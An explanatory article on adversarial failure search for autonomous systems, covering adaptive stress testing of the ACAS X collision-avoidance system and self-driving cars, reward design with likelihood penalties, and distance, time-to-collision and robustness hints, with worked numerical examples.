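# Reinforcement learning for finding failures of autonomous agents, and the problem of hand-designed rewards

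## Why failures of autonomous systems have to be searched for

Adversarial failure search tests an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or an aircraft's collision-avoidance software, by having another program, the adversary, try to make it fail in simulation. The adversary controls some of the conditions the system faces, such as how a pedestrian walks or how much error the car's sensors have. In the form covered here, the adversary learns by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It earns a reward when the system fails, and over many simulated episodes it learns how to cause failures. Engineers turned to this method because mature systems fail too rarely for them to wait for failures to occur. That rarity also makes the reward hard to design, because an adversary that almost never succeeds has almost nothing to learn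 from. Testers therefore usually add extra rewards, such as one for getting a pedestrian close to the car, but a badly chosen reward can spoil the search.

### A car at a pedestrian crossing

Suppose a car approaches a crossing as a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The car's driving software is the system under test. A simulator supplies the road, the pedestrian, the physics and the software's sensor readings. At each short time step, the software either brakes or carries on, and the adversary picks a disturbance, which is anything it may set at that step. Here it sets the pedestrian's acceleration and the error in the car's measurement of the pedestrian's position. A scenario is one episode from start to finish, and its starting conditions and sequence of disturbances determine how it ends.

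Testers have to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a violation of a safety property, a statement that some bad event will never occur. For the crossing, the property is that the car never hits the pedestrian. A liveness property states that some good event will eventually occur, for instance that the car gets past the crossing. A tester can refute a safety property with one recorded episode, but can't refute a liveness property with any finite recording, because the event could still occur after the recording ends.

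Many testers write the property in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time, so that a computer can check each episode. In aviation, for example, a property might be that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. Such a property depends on both the system and its surroundings, so testers cannot establish it by examining the car or aircraft alone.

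### The cost of random testing

The obvious test is to let the car drive among pedestrians who behave normally and count the collisions. With a good system the count is nearly always zero, but this is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose each run fails independently with probability $p$. The chance of $N$ clean runs is then $(1-p)^N$, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%. Since $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$, and $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ when $p$ is small, the bound is about $3/N$, which statisticians call the rule of three. After a thousand clean runs, a tester can claim with 95% confidence only that the car fails in fewer than about 3 runs in 1,000.

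Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to road miles in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years, or longer if there were any deaths. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would require driving until about 96 deaths had occurred, which would take the same hundred cars about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

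The benchmark has hardly moved since. *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026) put the rate for 2025 at 1.10. Fleets, however, have grown much larger. The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, within 4 million of the RAND figure. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, but it gives no separate result for deaths because it has not yet driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference. Its total also spans many software releases, while the rule of three assumes one unchanging system.

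The RAND calculation treats the car as if nothing were known about it except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for system-safety engineers, objects that no developer would put a car on the road without abundant precautions, so the miles only add to a confidence that exists before driving starts. This is surely a more realistic way to reason, but it does not make road testing sufficient. The same post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on the confidence held beforehand.

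Simulation removes the danger and most of the cost of test driving, but it doesn't make failures any less rare. If one ordinary crossing in ten million ends in a collision, random simulation needs ten million crossings, on average, to produce one. The engineers then have a single example to study, and they must start again after they change the software.

### Proving safety and searching for failures

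An alternative to sampling is to try to prove that the car is safe, using formal verification. Engineers build a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, then check whether any disturbance leads to a violation, either by exhaustively exploring the model's behaviour or by automated theorem proving. These methods can find a violation if one exists. They can also prove that there is none, which no finite number of tests of a complex system can do.

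Proof is difficult because it must cover every possible execution of a system, and the number of executions grows very quickly with the system's size. Researchers have verified properties of small neural networks by analysing their weights, but Corso and colleagues judge networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for such techniques. Modern driving software relies on large networks. A proof also holds only for the model it analyses, and pedestrians are notoriously hard to model.

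In black-box testing, the tester feeds in disturbances and observes the outcome, assuming nothing about the system's internals. This does not prove that the system is safe, but it requires very little access. In one case described in a Stanford AI Lab overview of the field, researchers found failures of an aircraft collision-avoidance system by controlling only the seed of the simulator's random-number generator, without seeing the simulator's state. Black-box testing therefore suits regulators and other outside testers when a manufacturer will not show them its code.

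When black-box testing finds no failures, it is unclear how confident one can be in the system. The Stanford AI Lab lists this among the open questions. The rule of three does not apply, because an adversary chooses its scenarios deliberately rather than drawing them independently from ordinary traffic.

### Three tasks that are easily confused

Write $x$ for a whole sequence of disturbances and $p(x)$ for its probability under a model of the environment, which testers build from expert knowledge or from recorded data. Corso and colleagues separate three things that a tester may want to know:

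- Falsification asks for any $x$ that makes the system violate the safety property.
- Most-likely-failure analysis asks for the $x$ with the highest $p(x)$ among all those that cause a violation.
- Failure-probability estimation asks for $P_{\text{fail}}$, the probability that a violation occurs when the environment produces disturbances according to $p$.

Falsification looks for any failure, so it needs no probability model. An adversary trained only for this may make a pedestrian sprint under the wheels, which shows only that a car cannot stop instantly. Searching for the most likely failure avoids many such cases, because a sprint at the worst possible moment is less probable than a slightly hesitant walk combined with an ordinary sensor error. Neither task estimates how often the car will crash. If an adversary causes a collision in 40 of 100 episodes, that rate reflects its skill at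 causing collisions, and the crash rate in ordinary traffic might still be one in ten million.

Even the exact probability of the most likely failure can greatly understate how often a system fails. If one failing scenario has a probability of one in a million, and ten thousand others have a probability of one in ten million each, the system fails about once in a thousand runs. Certification depends on this overall failure rate. To estimate it, testers mostly use importance sampling, which makes failures artificially frequent and then corrects the estimate accordingly. Reinforcement learning has served mainly for the other two tasks, falsification and the search for the most likely failure.

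### Reinforcement learning in outline

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the standard definition: an agent learns by trial and error to select actions that maximise its long-term return. In failure search the agent is the adversary. (The driving software may itself be a product of reinforcement learning, but it does not learn during the test.)

At every step the adversary observes the state, for example the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian. It then takes an action, which here is a disturbance. The simulator moves on to the next state and returns a reward, a single number that scores the step. The adversary's policy is the rule by which it goes from states to actions, or to probabilities of actions, and learning means changing that rule so as to increase the return, the sum of rewards over the episode:

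$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. According to *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), researchers set $\gamma$ below 1 to keep the sum of rewards finite when an episode may run forever, or to stabilize learning, and otherwise usually leave it at 1. A crossing is over in seconds and any collision comes at the very end, so heavy discounting would reduce the weight of the one event the tester cares about.

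The adversary must also explore. If it always repeated the best disturbance it had found so far, it would never discover a better one. A common method is to choose a random disturbance with some small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise choose the one that looks best.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sorts the field's algorithms into value-based, policy-based and model-based methods, and failure search has borrowed from each family:

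- Q-learning estimates the return that will follow each action in each state, and prefers the action with the highest estimate.
- Policy-gradient methods adjust the numerical parameters of the policy directly, in the direction that raises the expected return.
- Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree of the action sequences it has tried, plays each new branch out to the end in simulation, and uses the results to decide which branches to extend.

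The choice of method depends largely on the disturbances. The usual neural-network form of Q-learning compares every action, so it needs a short list of them, such as "speed up", "slow down" and "keep walking". Policy-gradient methods can set a pedestrian's acceleration to any value, but in their basic form they cannot reuse old episodes and may need many new ones. Tree search also works best with a limited set of actions, though researchers have addressed this by sampling candidate disturbances from a known distribution.

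### Why a learner suits the task

Carmakers have long tested with scripts in which, for example, a pedestrian steps out two seconds into the episode and walks at a fixed speed. Corso (2021) argues in *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* that such tests do not scale to complex systems and may miss failures that nobody foresaw. A scripted pedestrian also does not react to the car. If a new software version brakes half a second earlier, the pedestrian walks past a stationary car and the test is no longer useful. An adversary with a policy can respond within the episode by making the pedestrian pause when the car slows down and step forward again when the car starts to move.

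A computer could instead search for a better script by optimising the entire sequence of disturbances at once. This works for short episodes and requires no access to the simulator's state. But the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the episode. For example, five possible accelerations at each of 50 steps give about $9 \times 10^{34}$ sequences. A policy only has to select a disturbance for the current state at each step, and what is learned in one episode carries over to others that pass through similar states. Corso and colleagues therefore consider policies potentially easier to optimise, and usable over long episodes.

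An adversary that can react has an advantage over a fixed sequence of actions when starting positions vary, or when parts of the environment outside its control behave unpredictably. If every episode starts from the same position and the simulator adds no randomness, the car responds identically to the same actions each time, so a well-chosen fixed sequence does as well as any policy.

However, Corso and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can require many more simulations than optimisation or path planning, and that its training procedures are complex and sometimes brittle. An untrained adversary is also little better than random testing. If it is rewarded only for collisions, it has to cause some by chance before it can learn to cause more.

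## Failure search as a sequential decision problem

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015), Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues framed the search for the most likely failure as a reinforcement learning problem. They were testing a prototype system that warns airline pilots of impending collisions. Other researchers have since applied their method, adaptive stress testing, to self-driving cars, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes it for maritime systems in almost the same terms.

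### The problem and its reward

Before the search begins, the tester fixes a starting state and names a set $E$ of failure states, for example all states in which the car touches the pedestrian. At each time step $t$ the adversary picks a disturbance $x_t$. The model of the environment gives that disturbance a probability $p(x_t \mid s_t)$, which may depend on the current state $s_t$. The probability of the whole episode is the product of these numbers, and the task is to make the product as large as possible while still ending in a failure:

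$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{n-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{n-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_n \in E$$

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each disturbance is independent of earlier ones, given the current state. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), a longer account of the aircraft work, makes this assumption explicit.

The adversary works the simulator through three functions:

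- Initialize puts the simulator back in the starting state.
- Step applies one disturbance, advances the simulation by one time step, and returns the probability of the disturbance and whether a failure has occurred.
- IsTerminal reports whether the episode is over, because of a failure or because time has run out.

None of them requires access to the code of the system under test.

A reinforcement learner maximises a sum of rewards, whereas the problem asks for the largest product that meets a condition. The following reward bridges the gap:

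$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{when an episode ends in failure} \\ -\alpha & \text{when time runs out without a failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{for each disturbance along the way} \end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive number that the tester chooses. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the adversary receives a penalty for each disturbance, and a larger one for improbable disturbances. This penalty is called the likelihood term. The natural logarithm is −0.69 for a disturbance of probability 0.5 and −4.61 for one of probability 0.01.

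If rewards are not discounted, the return of a failing episode is

$$G = \sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) = \log \prod_{t} p(x_t \mid s_t)$$

which is the logarithm of the episode's probability. A larger probability always has a larger logarithm, so the failing episode with the highest return is also the most probable one. An episode without a failure returns the logarithm of its own probability minus $\alpha$. Provided $\alpha$ is large enough, all such episodes score below the best failure, and the highest return of all belongs to the most likely failure.

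The adversary must also control everything random in the simulator, or it maximises an average over many outcomes instead of the score of a single episode. The argument also fails under discounting, which penalises late disturbances less than early ones, so the adversary gains by delaying improbable behaviour. Lee and colleagues set the discount factor to 1 so that the reward accounts properly for the probabilities.

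*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) and *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) both summarize the method but print the step reward with an extra minus sign. Taken literally, that formula would give the adversary more reward for less probable disturbances. Both papers also list negative values of $\alpha$, which would turn the penalty into a bonus. Their explanations in words, however, agree with the reward given here.

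### How large the penalty has to be

To see what $\alpha$ does, suppose an episode lasts three steps and the adversary can choose among three paths. Every disturbance incurs its penalty, including the last.

| Path | Step probabilities | Path probability | Return with $\alpha = 5$ | Return with $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.61 |
| Failure B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.001 | −6.91 | −6.91 |
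| Safe path | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.729 | −5.32 | −10.32 |

With $\alpha = 5$, the adversary correctly chooses failure A. If the engineers then repair the fault behind A, failure B remains, but the safe path scores higher, so the adversary learns to leave the system alone. A tester who looked only at the best path would conclude that the system was safe. With $\alpha = 10$, B scores higher than the safe path, and the search reports it.

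In general, $\alpha$ must exceed $\ln(p_{\text{safe}}/p_{\text{fail}})$, where $p_{\text{safe}}$ is the probability of the most likely safe path and $p_{\text{fail}}$ is the probability of the most likely failure. For B, this bound is $\ln(0.729/0.001)$, or about 6.6. Testers don't know $p_{\text{fail}}$ beforehand, but the bound grows only logarithmically as failures become rarer, so a moderate $\alpha$ is enough even for very rare ones. A failure a billion times less probable than the most likely safe path needs an $\alpha$ of only about 21. The required value rises as the system improves, so a penalty that worked for one software version may be too small for the next.

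Methods that score a whole sequence of disturbances at once can avoid the problem. Corso and colleagues describe an objective to minimise that equals $-p(x)$ for a failing sequence and a measure of the remaining safety margin for any other. Every failure then ranks ahead of every safe sequence, whatever their probabilities. Adaptive stress testing instead penalises the adversary for unlikely disturbances at each step, before the outcome of the episode is known, so the final penalty for not reaching a failure has to outweigh the accumulated step penalties.

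The simplest choice is an infinite penalty for every safe path, which Lee and colleagues used in their original formula. This ensures that no safe path scores better than a failure, but it also gives all safe paths the same score. As they acknowledge, the search is then little more than random sampling until it finds a failure. They therefore replaced the infinite penalty with one that grew with the miss distance, the distance between the two aircraft at their closest point. A large constant penalty would have worked little better than an infinite one, because only the likelihood term would then distinguish one safe path from another, and that term favours ordinary behaviour.

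Lee and colleagues state that they used the miss distance as a heuristic, or hand-designed hint, in all of their aircraft experiments, so the results below are not evidence that the search works without one. Koren and colleagues' summary of the method lists the aircraft application as having an infinite penalty and no heuristic, which is true of the original formula but not of the experiments.

### Near misses between aircraft

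The system under test was a prototype of ACAS X, software that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Both systems track nearby traffic and advise the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed, usually 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time.

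In the simulator, every aircraft carried ACAS X and had perfect sensors. Pilots obeyed advisories exactly, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for any later one. The adversary controlled the pilots' turns and changes of speed, and it also controlled their climbs and descents when they were not carrying out an advisory. The probabilities of these maneuvers came from a statistical model built from radar records of the national airspace.

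The administration had provided ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal memory the testers could neither read nor set, so the adversary had no state to observe. Lee and colleagues therefore made the adversary's action a seed for the simulator's random-number generator. This number determines everything the generator produces next, so choosing a seed amounts to choosing a disturbance, although the adversary can't tell in advance which one. The same seeds always reproduce the same flight, so the search can return to an earlier moment by restarting the simulator and replaying the seeds that led there. It uses that list of seeds in place of the hidden state.

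They used a version of Monte Carlo tree search. At each point in the tree, the algorithm either draws a new seed or goes back to one it has tried. A cap on the number of different seeds, $0.5 \times N^{0.85}$ after $N$ visits, forces it to return to old ones often enough to learn their value; 2,000 visits allow about 320 seeds. Among the seeds already tried, it picks the one with the highest value of

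$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $Q$ is the average return that has followed the seed, $n$ is the number of times the algorithm has tried it, and $c$ sets the weight given to exploration. Beyond the edge of the tree it draws seeds at random until the flight ends, which is ordinary simulation. The best flight may well turn up in this random part, so Lee and colleagues had the program keep a separate record of the best one so far. Seeds have a drawback, however. Two neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so success with one tells the search nothing about the other.

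Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, using 2,000 simulated flights of up to 50 seconds for each, and found a near mid-air collision in 18. With half as many flights, they found one in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. These figures measure how often the search succeeded, not the risk of a collision. In almost six million two-aircraft encounters sampled from the radar-based model, a later version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision in about one of every 5,700. The results also don't show why the search found no collision in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters. In some, a failure may have been impossible from the starting positions, and in others the search may have missed it.

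Random sampling with the same computing time found no near mid-air collisions, even with the largest budgets of roughly 2,500 seconds per encounter. Tree search found more of them as its budget grew. This is strong evidence for the method as a whole, but it does not show how much of the advantage came from the tree and how much from the miss distance, because random sampling used neither to choose its next flight.

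Many of the two-aircraft failures depended on bad timing. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond to an advisory to climb. By then the pilot's aircraft was below the other one, so it climbed towards it, and a reversed advisory came too late. Other failures required a very tight turn and a steep descent, or a pilot who began by accelerating hard against the advisory. In some, an aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards another just as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues consider such flying extremely rare. They think the sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than their model implies, because ACAS X also alerts pilots early to nearby traffic, and the simulator left those alerts out.

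A more revealing failure involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, telling one to go up and the other down, so an aircraft between two others can receive contradictory messages. Normally it stays level and the others go round it. The search found encounters in which all three received contradictory messages, were told to keep to the same climb rate, and converged without gaining any vertical separation. It had rediscovered a real design flaw that the ACAS X and TCAS developers already knew about and were working on.

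### Searching for failures that only one system has

An agency about to replace one system with another most wants to know where the new one does worse. In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues ran two simulators side by side, one with ACAS X and the other with TCAS, and gave both the same seeds. The simulated flights are identical until the two systems give different advice.

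Let $F_1$ be the final score in the ACAS X simulator, with a fixed bonus for a failure and a penalty equal to the miss distance otherwise, and let $F_2$ be the same score in the TCAS simulator. The adversary maximises

$$F_1 - F_2 + \sum_t \left( \log p^{(1)}_t + \log p^{(2)}_t \right)$$

The search's reward is therefore highest when ACAS X fails, TCAS succeeds, and both flights are probable. The researchers added a heavy penalty for pilots who accelerated hard against an advisory, because the ACAS X team already knew about those cases and wanted to find others.

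Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters, which took three hours each on a single processor, or about 8,100 processor-hours in total. They kept the ten best paths from each search. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained a near mid-air collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS, and they came from only 10 encounters. When they swapped the roles of the two systems, they found 39 paths, from 22 encounters, with a near mid-air collision with TCAS but not with ACAS X. They call the 39% increase reassuring, because random-sampling studies had also found ACAS X safer, with a probability of near mid-air collision 17% to 54% below that of TCAS. However, paths from a single search are likely to be variants of one another, so it is fairer to compare the number of encounters, 10 against 22. These counts still show only how often a search succeeded, so the evidence for which system fails less often comes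 from the sampling studies.

The individual cases are more informative than the counts. In one encounter, where an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, TCAS prevented a near miss that ACAS X did not, because it advised both pilots early enough. ACAS X tends to alert later, which spares pilots many unnecessary warnings but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In an encounter where TCAS failed, it told the aircraft to cross in altitude, then reversed its advice shortly before they crossed. The original advice would apparently have worked. RTCA, which sets the relevant aviation standards, accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and Lee and colleagues report that their results contributed to the case for certification.

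### A pedestrian in front of a car

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to driving and tried a neural-network policy in place of tree search. In their scenarios, a car approaches a crossing on a two-lane street at 25 miles per hour, with no other traffic, while one or two pedestrians walk across at 1.4 metres per second. The car's software is an adapted version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle in front. It treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as that vehicle and ignores anyone who is not yet in the road. The researchers knew about this weakness but left it in place because their aim was to test the search.

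For each pedestrian the adversary sets six numbers at every step:

- the pedestrian's acceleration, along the road and across it;
- the error in the car's measurement of the pedestrian's velocity, in the same two directions;
- the error in its measurement of the pedestrian's position, again in both directions.

The environment model treats all six variables as independent and normally distributed around zero, so on average a pedestrian stays on course and the sensor readings are correct.

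The reward differed from the formula above. An episode without a collision received a penalty of 10,000 plus 1,000 times the final distance between car and pedestrian. Each disturbance received a penalty of $\log(1+M)$, where $M$ is its Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far it lies from the average after each component is scaled by its usual spread. The researchers present this penalty as a stand-in for probability, but it can rank paths differently. Under a normal distribution, the correct penalty is $M^2/2$, apart from a constant. One large disturbance with $M = 3$ should therefore have a penalty of 4.5, and three small ones with $M = 1$ should have a total penalty of 1.5, because they are about 20 times more probable. With the substitute, the penalties are 1.39 for the large disturbance and 2.08 for the three small ones. The adversary can therefore earn a higher reward with one large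 disturbance than with several small ones, and the collisions it finds are the most likely only according to this substitute. The neural-network runs also used a discount factor of 0.99.

Tree search chose seeds, as in the aircraft work. The neural-network policy observed the pedestrians' positions and speeds relative to the car and set the disturbances directly. The researchers counted calls to the Step function, which took up most of the computing time. The table gives starting distances from the centre of the car's lane.

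| Pedestrians | Calls, tree search | Calls, neural network | Return, tree search | Same, ignoring sensor error | Return, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m away | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One, 4 m away | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two, on opposite sides, 2 m and 5 m away | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −161 | −104 | −52 |

The neural network found collisions with better returns in every case, partly because it can learn to keep sensor errors close to zero. A seed produces some error in every measurement, and the small penalties for these errors add up over 100 steps. The network can also steer two pedestrians separately, while a single seed fixes the movements of both.

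The network's speed advantage is less clear than it looks. Koren and colleagues write that it needed less than 1% of the calls that tree search did, but it needed 43% for the pedestrian 4 metres away. They also multiplied the average count for a tree search by 100, to represent the number of calls needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search took an average of 4.9 million calls to find a collision in the first case, 18,500 in the second and 16 million in the third. Compared with a single search, the network needed 6 and 16 times fewer calls in two of the cases and about 43 times more in the easiest one. The counts are also not fully comparable, because the tree search count stops at the first collision, while the network's count covers its training until it settled on a solution.

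Only one of the three collisions pointed to a fault in the car. Hitting the pedestrian who started 4 metres away required almost no disturbance, because the software ignored people approaching the road until they were in it. The obvious remedy is to make the software account for people before they leave the kerb. In the other two cases, the researchers blame the pedestrian, who turned towards the car. The reward counted any collision as a success, regardless of who was at fault.

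### Whether the most likely failure bounds the others

Koren and colleagues give two reasons for wanting the most likely failure. It can reveal a weakness that engineers can fix, and its likelihood is an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. The bound may not hold for the failure that a search returns, because the search can miss the most likely one.

If a search returns a failure with a probability of one in a million, the most likely failure is at least that probable. One in a million is also an upper limit only if the search has found the most likely failure, which the algorithms do not guarantee in any finite time. In the crossing experiment, tree search returned a collision with a score of −131, but the neural network found one with a score of −62, so it would have been wrong to treat the tree search result as an upper limit.

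Koren and Kochenderfer provide a cleaner test with a crossing scenario designed so that average behaviour leads to a collision and the best possible return is known to be zero. They trained three search methods for 100 rounds each, with the distance hint on. All three found collisions quickly, but none achieved a return near zero. Two did after further training that started from the collisions already found. Even in a scenario built to be easy, the first results did not show the best possible return, and in a real test nobody knows that return in advance.

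The bound also depends on the probability model. Small errors in the model accumulate over an episode. If it understates the probability of every disturbance by a factor of 1.2, it understates the probability of a 50-step episode by a factor of about 9,000. Assuming that disturbances are independent across steps can cause even larger errors. Suppose a sensor has a 1% chance of a large error at any step. The model then gives ten such errors in a row a probability of $10^{-20}$. But if the cause is dirt on the lens and each error has a 90% chance of continuing into the next step, the true probability is about 0.4%. The search would report some other failure instead of the dirty lens, and the supposed bound would be far too low.

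Even a perfect search with a perfect model bounds only the probability of any single failure from a given starting state. Lee and colleagues fixed the initial positions of the aircraft before each search, so the result for one encounter doesn't carry over to the next. The total probability of all failures may also be much larger than the bound on each one.

When disturbances are continuous, any exact sequence of accelerations has a probability of zero. The researchers therefore use probability density, which shows how concentrated the probability is around a value. The badly timed altitude crossing described earlier had a density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$, which is not the probability that it will happen. Densities also depend on the units. Measuring a speed in metres per second instead of feet per second multiplies its density by 3.3 at every step. This changes the total density of a 48-second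 flight more than that of a 36-second one, and can reverse which of the two ranks as more likely.

Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, describe adaptive stress testing as a search for the mode, or highest point, of the distribution of failures. With many variables, the mode can be unlike what usually happens. In the crossing model, the most probable value of each of the six numbers is zero, but a typical draw of all six lies at a Mahalanobis distance of about 2.4 from zero. The most likely collision therefore has almost no sensor error, although every real drive has some.

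## Rewarding the adversary for closing the distance

When every safe episode ends with the same penalty, the adversary searches almost at random until it causes its first failure. Researchers call such a reward sparse. If an untrained adversary causes a collision in one episode out of 100,000, it has a 99% chance of causing none in its first 1,000 episodes of training.

The likelihood term can even steer the adversary away from failures. Suppose that at each step the pedestrian walks normally with probability 0.9 or swerves with probability 0.1, and that a collision requires a swerve at each of ten particular steps. An untrained adversary that chooses the two equally often causes a collision about once in 1,024 episodes. But the reward for a swerve is 2.2 lower than for a normal step, and before the first collision the adversary has only this difference to learn from. Once it swerves on only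 5% of steps, the chance of a collision is about one in ten trillion.

Testers therefore add a reward term that is higher for a near miss than for a distant one. This is a form of reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning.

### Hints in common use

The mildest hint is the one from the crossing experiment, a single charge for the miss distance at the end of a safe episode. With $d_T$ for that distance and $\beta$ for its weight, the final reward becomes

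$$-\alpha - \beta d_T$$

Suppose $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 1$ per metre. In one safe episode, an ordinary walk with probability 0.729 leaves the pedestrian 20 metres from the car. In another, an unusual walk with probability 0.01 leaves the pedestrian 2 metres away. Without the hint, the returns are −10.3 and −14.6, so the adversary learns to prefer the ordinary walk. Adding the hint changes the returns to −30.3 and −16.6, so the adversary learns to prefer the near miss.

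The distance penalty does not change the ranking among failures, because it applies only to episodes that end without one. It can only lower the returns of those safe episodes, so none of them can overtake a failure that previously ranked above it.

The distance can be something other than the physical gap between two bodies. Koren and colleagues give the example of a cart balancing a pole, where failure means the pole tips too far or the cart travels too far from its starting point. The adversary pushes the cart, and the hint measures how far the final state is from either limit.

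Other hints pay the adversary at every step. The simplest is the inverse distance, $1/d$, which is 0.1 at 10 metres and 0.5 at 2 metres. Lu, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *DeepQTest*, used a logarithm instead. Leaving out a rescaling step, their distance reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -\ln(d/10) & \text{if } d \le 10 \text{ metres} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

which gives 0.7 at 5 metres and 1.6 at 2 metres.

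A gap of 8 metres is dangerous at one speed and harmless at another. To allow for this, a tester can compare the gap with the distance the car needs to stop. With speed $v$, reaction time $t_r$ and braking deceleration $b$, the stopping distance and the relative shortfall are

$$d_{\text{safe}} = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b}, \qquad r = \max\left(0,\; \frac{d_{\text{safe}} - d}{d_{\text{safe}}}\right)$$

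A car travelling at 25 miles per hour, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, needs about 16 metres to stop, so an 8-metre gap scores 0.5. At half the speed, the car needs only 5.4 metres, so the same gap scores zero.

A score of this kind can serve as a proxy for the probability of a collision, which DeepCollision tries to raise. *Learning Configurations of Operating Environment of Autonomous Vehicles to Maximize their Collisions* (2023) describes this system, which uses Q-learning with a neural network to change the traffic, weather and time of day around a car. It caused more collisions than random or greedy choices did. But when Lu and colleagues checked its output against their own rules for realism, 239 of its 243 collision scenarios on two of the four test roads broke them. In some, noon turned instantly into night or a truck appeared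 right beside the car, and the reward gave the adversary no reason to avoid such changes.

AVASTRA, the system in *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2024), also bases its reward on collision probability. The adversary's reward equals that probability when it is above 0.2 and is −1 otherwise, except that an actual collision brings a much larger reward.

Time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A gap of 10 metres leaves one second if it is closing at 10 metres per second, and ten seconds at 1 metre per second. Lu and colleagues rewarded time to collision using the same logarithmic form as their distance reward, with a threshold of 7 seconds instead of 10 metres. They also tried rewarding jerk, the rate at which the car's acceleration changes, which is a measure of passenger discomfort.

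Lu and colleagues compared the three rewards on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in 320 simulated runs each. The adversary trained on time to collision caused a collision in 256 runs, or 80%. The published effect sizes imply collision rates of about 23% for random choices and 13% for a greedy strategy, which tried every available change to the surroundings and kept the one with the best immediate reward. The greedy strategy used the same hint as the trained adversary, so the hint was evidently of little use without some ability to look ahead. The distance reward did about as well as time to collision. The jerk reward led to significantly fewer collisions in three of the four weather conditions, but produced a wider variety of scenarios. Lu and colleagues did not train an adversary on collisions alone, so their experiment does not show how much any of the hints contributed.

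### Scoring a formula instead of a distance

Testers who have written the safety property in temporal logic can derive a hint from the formula itself. The formula's robustness, $\rho$, is a number that is positive when the system satisfies the property and negative when it violates it. Its size is the margin. For "the speed never exceeds 120", the robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in the episode. For the near mid-air collision, with horizontal separation $h_t$ and vertical separation $z_t$ in feet, it is

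$$\rho = \min_t \; \max(h_t - 500,\; z_t - 100)$$

The maximum appears because the aircraft are safe if either separation is large enough, and the minimum because they must be safe at every moment.

This approach covers any property a tester can write down, but the score can guide the search poorly. Two aircraft that are 2,000 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically have a margin of 1,500 feet. Bringing them to the same altitude makes the situation worse but leaves the margin unchanged, because only the horizontal separation counts at that point. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that this nesting of minima and maxima, together with the complexity of the simulated system, generally makes robustness non-smooth and non-convex, which is why heuristic and derivative-free search are widely used.

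Robustness depends on the worst moment of an episode, whereas a reinforcement learner adds up rewards from all its moments. Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, bridged this difference with an exponential. At each step the adversary receives

$$r_t = e^{-\rho_t} - 1$$

where $\rho_t$ is the margin at that step, and there is no discounting. A margin of 5 gives −0.99, a margin of zero gives 0, and a violation by 5 gives 147. One deep violation can therefore outweigh many safe steps, so the sum roughly tracks the worst moment.

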